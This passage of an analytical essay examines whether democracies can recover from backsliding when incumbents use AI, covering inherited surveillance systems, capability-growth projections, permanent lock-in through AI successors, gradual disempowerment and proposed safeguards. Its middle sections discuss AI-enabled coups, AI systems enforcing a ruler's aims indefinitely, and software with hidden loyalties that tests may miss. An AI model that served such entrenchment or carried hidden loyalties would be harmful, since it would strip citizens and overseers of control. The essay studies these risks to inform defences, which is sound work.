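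A government with a very large majority can avoid the delay, but it still risks setting a precedent that later governments could abuse. The next party to win two-thirds of Hungary's parliament will be able to cite the removal of the president, whatever Magyar's reasons were. Higher legal barriers help only against smaller majorities. Germany's constitution sets out the basic structure of its Constitutional Court, so a simple majority can't change it. A similar rule might have stopped PiS, which had only a simple majority, but not Fidesz, which had the two-thirds needed to amend Hungary's constitution.

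Waiting also harms ordinary people. Polish litigants whose cases went to improperly appointed judges can seek compensation from the European Court of Human Rights, but that can take years and does not fix Poland's courts. A shortcut is therefore easiest to justify when delay does continuing harm, the measure is temporary and an independent court can review it. Sienkiewicz's takeover met the first condition better than the other two.

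### What a government might inherit from an AI-enabled incumbent

No country has yet had to rebuild after an incumbent who relied heavily on AI to run the state. The argument that AI could make rebuilding harder therefore rests partly on evidence from older technology and partly on inference.

Surveillance records and tools outlast the governments that used them. Poland's prosecutors were still working through the Pegasus cases years after the services stopped using the spyware. In Brazil, the intelligence agency Abin tracked people's phones without court approval under Bolsonaro, using the Israeli software FirstMile. Federal police investigated after Lula took office, and in 2025 they accused Abin's new director, whom Lula appointed, of obstructing them. If he did, he may have acted more to protect the agency than to protect Bolsonaro's government, but the effect would have been similar.

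A new government may well keep an AI system for searching everyone's records, though this is an inference. Police would also use it to catch murderers and tax evaders, so a minister who shut it down would look careless. The new government might also want it for investigating the old one, whose leaders are now the opposition. Hichilema's cybercrime law shows that new governments can extend such powers, although it did not involve inherited AI.

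A new government could also be unable to reconstruct its predecessor's automated decisions if officials had deleted the logs or a supplier had withdrawn the version of the model they used. Nobody has documented such a case, though citizens and judges have faced a similar problem. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI, a system that combined government records to find possible welfare fraud. The state had refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk, so neither the court nor the people affected could check it.

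Suppose that an incumbent's tax office used AI to choose 10,000 businesses for audits, and that opposition donors owned 2% of all businesses. If donors' businesses were otherwise similar to the rest, an unbiased system would have chosen about 200 of them. If it chose 1,000, the new government would have good reason to suspect political targeting, even without seeing the software's rules. But it could not tell which 200 or so of those audits would have happened anyway. Poland has the same difficulty with its judges. The flaws in the judicial council that chose them are well known, but no one can tell which of them a fair council would also have chosen.

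The loss of experienced officials is the most speculative of these problems. Governments can shrink quickly, as the US federal workforce did in 2025 when it lost roughly 300,000 people. Agencies were expanding their use of AI at the time, but most of the departures had causes other than AI. If AI did replace many civil servants, a new government would have fewer people who remembered how an office worked before the incumbent changed it. Poland could still turn to thousands of judges appointed before 2018, but a tax office that had automated its casework ten years earlier might have no experienced inspectors left, and training new ones would take years.

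### Why digital holdovers may be easier to remove

Digital systems also keep evidence. A log can show who searched for a journalist's name and when, whereas a minister's spoken instruction leaves no record. East Germany's secret police tore up files by hand as their regime collapsed, and archivists have spent decades piecing together fragments from about 16,000 sacks. AI could have helped the secret police compile those files, but it could also help investigators read the ones that survive.

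This depends on the archive surviving. Officials can erase digital files faster than paper, and Fidesz's party director was already urging defeated candidates to delete sensitive information two days after the election. A court or an independent auditor could protect the evidence by holding copies that the government could not alter. An incumbent planning to abuse the system would have good reason to refuse this safeguard, so legislators would need to require it beforehand.

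Software is also easier to replace than a judge, because it has no tenure and a minister can often end a contract without asking parliament or the president. Nawrocki can veto a law on judicial appointments, but not a ministry's choice of program for sorting its files. Amsterdam dropped its biased welfare system after testing it. Replacement would be slower if a law required the system, or if the state had no staff who could do the work while engineers built a new one. A government would also have to check for hidden instructions or loyalties, which current tests might miss.

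A new minister could therefore get rid of an inherited surveillance system much more quickly than Poland can settle the status of 3,000 judges. But he might not want to, because he would now control the system.

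## Would there still be time to recover if AI keeps advancing?

Voters who want to remove a government usually have to wait for the next election. Parliamentary terms last up to four years in Poland and Hungary, while presidents serve four-year terms in Brazil and a single five-year term in South Korea. V-Dem found that successful recoveries took about one electoral cycle on average. In those cases, however, an incumbent's tools rarely changed much between elections. Fidesz had governed Hungary for eight years before its allies gathered most of the friendly media into one foundation. If AI greatly increased a government's power within a single term, an opposition that could have won at the start of the term might lose at the end.

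### What four years of doubling would mean

The usual measure of AI's speed is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over the period from 2019 to 2025. Progress has been faster recently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, using the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. If the doubling time stays constant, then:

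Growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

The table starts from the 16-hour tasks that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in four years | Length of task after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64-fold | About 4,000-fold | 33 years of one person's work |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 116-fold | 11 months |
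| 12 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 6 weeks |

These numbers are not a forecast of political control, and the trend may slow. If the horizon doubled every four months for the first year of the term and then once a year for the next three, it would grow 64-fold instead of 4,000-fold.

Nobody can yet reliably measure how AI performs on the longest tasks either. METR considers its own results unreliable beyond 16 hours. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan call benchmark testing "effectively impossible" for very long tasks, partly because of the cost. In May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither it nor the code. The group still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can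 work for very long periods without getting stuck.

METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than the tools improve. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it would have quadrupled in that time. The survey may miss firms that already used AI and began to use it more, but government offices are unlikely to adopt AI much faster than businesses.

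Expert forecasts differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. These are forecasts of different milestones, since the institute's definition requires AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a country whose next election is in 2028 or 2030 faces very different risks depending on which forecast is closer to correct.

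### The case that rule could become permanent

An opposition can recover from losing one more election. For lock-in, a ruler would have to survive everything that has ended dictatorships before. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed those causes in book chapter extracts he posted on Econlib (2005). Hitler's regime ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let most people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can produce equally committed successors. It can isolate the country to shield them from foreign ideas, but the country then falls behind its rivals. He therefore worried most about technology that solves the succession problem and about moves towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

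North Korea is an exception to Caplan's dilemma. As he would expect, the country has fallen far behind its much richer democratic neighbor, South Korea. But the regime has survived without any help from AI, and the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son.

Caplan also thought that better surveillance, control of people's behaviour and longer lives for leaders could make such rule last, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. AI might go further by making a human successor unnecessary, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Human heirs can misunderstand or abandon a ruler's aims, but a digital system could store a detailed record of them in many copies and compare the copies to correct errors. AI systems as capable as people could apply the record to new situations and run the institutions that enforced it. *AGI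 and Lock-In* argues that if those institutions were also strong enough to defeat any challenger, they could pursue the same aims for millions of years. Forethought thinks the leader of an AI-enabled coup could even replace the allies who had helped him, leaving no inner circle to turn on him.

This argument is about what is technically possible, and it assumes that the ruler has already won. Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could produce societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in most important century* he later listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Later work by Finnveden and his co-authors is much more careful about storage and error correction, but it explains less about how an elected leader with ministers, courts and foreign rivals would win in the first place.

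*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence over their government without a coup or a plan. Governments have had to pay attention to citizens because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. If AI did most of the work, it would also generate most of the tax revenue, and if it staffed the police and army, the government would have less to fear from a population that refused to cooperate. Parliaments and elections could continue, but a government would lose less by rolling back civil liberties. Generous welfare payments would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

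Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and answer less to the people they barely tax. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong for the two Gulf monarchies, which have spent heavily on their citizens without giving them much power.

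Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on natural resources did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had become an obstacle to democracy after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, which suggests that new revenue is less dangerous where elections already decide who controls it. Citizens can still vote out a government that no longer needs their taxes, as long as it counts their votes. Their loss of economic leverage therefore matters most when an incumbent is deciding whether to stop doing so.

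### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with fellow computer scientist Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the sequence he and Kapoor have in mind: researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people and firms start using the products, and organisations then change their procedures, laws and norms to make real use of them. Each step takes time, so faster progress in the laboratory may not speed up the last step much.

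A review of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, found mostly statistical techniques that were decades old. Institutions had reasons to be careful. One tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for hospitals to approve it. The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and it expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt the most powerful systems early. But frequent use doesn't show that an institution has handed over decisions,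 since an official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still refuse to sign them.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept an important limit to their argument: an attacker can do harm without the slow process of changing an organisation. An incumbent who has a small loyal team use AI to break into phones or sort stolen messages is acting like an attacker, and needs few other people to change how they work. But an incumbent who wants the whole tax service to run on AI has to reorganise thousands of jobs, and may have to change the law. Slow diffusion therefore protects the independence of officials better than it protects the opposition's phones. It also gives weaker protection against a government that does not mind mistakes, since hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly in large part because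 they fear errors.

Incumbents have often lost power through their own mistakes. In the few countries where democracy eroded but survived, according to V-Dem, the leader had typically made serious errors such as mismanaging the economy or letting corruption spread at the top. Some autocrats have called a referendum because they overestimated their support, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile in 1988. Better AI advice might prevent some of these mistakes, but rulers have to be willing to listen to it, and Fidesz's leaders preferred the pollsters who told them they were winning. Economic failure removes leaders less reliably than this record suggests, because V-Dem was describing leaders who lost. Venezuela's economy collapsed under Maduro, and he stayed in power for years afterwards.

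Rival states and companies are a further obstacle to permanent rule. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that hostile states can catch up within months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival four months behind can complete tasks half as long, which is a real but not hopeless disadvantage. Such a small gap would make it hard for any government to dominate the world. It would help an opposition party at home less, because the party might have the same model as the government but would not have its records or its police.

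### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether AI replaces people or only assists them. Suppose that bringing a legal case against an opponent takes 100 hours, of which 90 are paperwork and 10 are the time of judges, prosecutors and police. If AI makes the paperwork *k* times faster, the number of cases the same staff can bring is multiplied by:

100 ÷ (10 + 90 ÷ *k*)

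The government can bring 9.3 times as many cases with *k* at 116, and just under 10 times as many with *k* at 4,000. The two growth rates differ enormously but allow almost the same number of cases, because the ten human hours set the limit. Ten times as many prosecutions could still cripple an opposition party. But each one would need a judge, who could throw it out, and only replacing the judges and police would remove both the limit and the chance of refusal.

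In a 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI cannot yet perform any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. The AI Futures Project does not dispute that AI cannot yet replace professionals, but it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of 2025, after which such limits would no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if research became very fast, because the effects would still depend on people putting the results to use. Evidence that a government had let AI make final decisions about detention or the use of force would strongly support the worried side, much more than another impressive test score would.

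They also disagree about who will control the best systems. If AI speeds up AI research, Forethought expects that the leading developer could pull far ahead of the rest, and a head of state might then demand exclusive access. The estimated lag of a few months would no longer apply. If several companies and countries stay close, an incumbent will find it harder to get tools that nobody else can study or counter. Even so, a government doesn't need the world's best model to search its own tax records, so a lead matters more for coups and conquest than for slower forms of backsliding.

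The remaining disagreement is over whether legislatures and courts can respond in time. Their record on AI is discouraging. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's main duties for high-risk systems have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). That gap of more than six and a half years is longer than any term of office described above. South Korea's parliament, by contrast, ended martial law in a few hours because the constitution already set out the procedure. A legislature can act quickly when it has a rule to invoke, but it may need years to write one, and it probably won't write one once the incumbent's party controls it.

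### Keeping elections and oversight ahead

Forethought concludes that safeguards must be in place before AI can meaningfully help a coup. Besides the rules for military AI, it recommends that legislatures as well as governments hire people who understand the technology, and that developers share their best systems with several independent bodies. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that there are some he could not remove alone, such as restrictions enforced by the software itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives reason to doubt this, since a government can exclude a supplier whose restrictions it dislikes.

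*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build the capacity to oversee transformative AI now, because there is a real possibility that it will arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. An incumbent could inherit that capacity and misuse it. Kapoor and Narayanan raise a related objection to emergency restrictions on AI, which they fear would permanently expand executive power. They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across many institutions. They note that software companies and users learned to withstand internet worms through better testing and faster repairs, while the public kept its access to computers. But those defenders were protecting themselves against outsiders, and an election office that depends on the government for its budget and security is in a weaker position when the government is the threat.

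The best evidence concerns ordinary electoral safeguards. V-Dem reports that the integrity of elections, including the independence of the bodies that run them, played a part in almost half of all U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Because this figure covers only recoveries, it doesn't measure how often the same safeguards failed, and none of those countries faced an incumbent with advanced AI. Still, the evidence comes from real attempts to stay in power, and nobody has tested the AI-specific proposals against such attempts.

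*Position* proposes that governments tax AI use while they still have reason to care what citizens want. The tax could pay for public services if wages fell, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI companies and less dependent on workers, the condition Kulveit and colleagues fear. Passing the tax early would help only if later governments could not easily redirect the money.

Any of these arrangements can disappear if a majority turns against it. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it independent technical advice, then stopped funding it in 1995 after control of both chambers changed hands. Powers can also outlast their justification, so a legislature could make AI surveillance laws expire before the next election unless it votes to renew them. Congress attached expiry dates to parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed in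 2001 after the September 11 attacks. It renewed them repeatedly, and three of the powers did not lapse until 2020.
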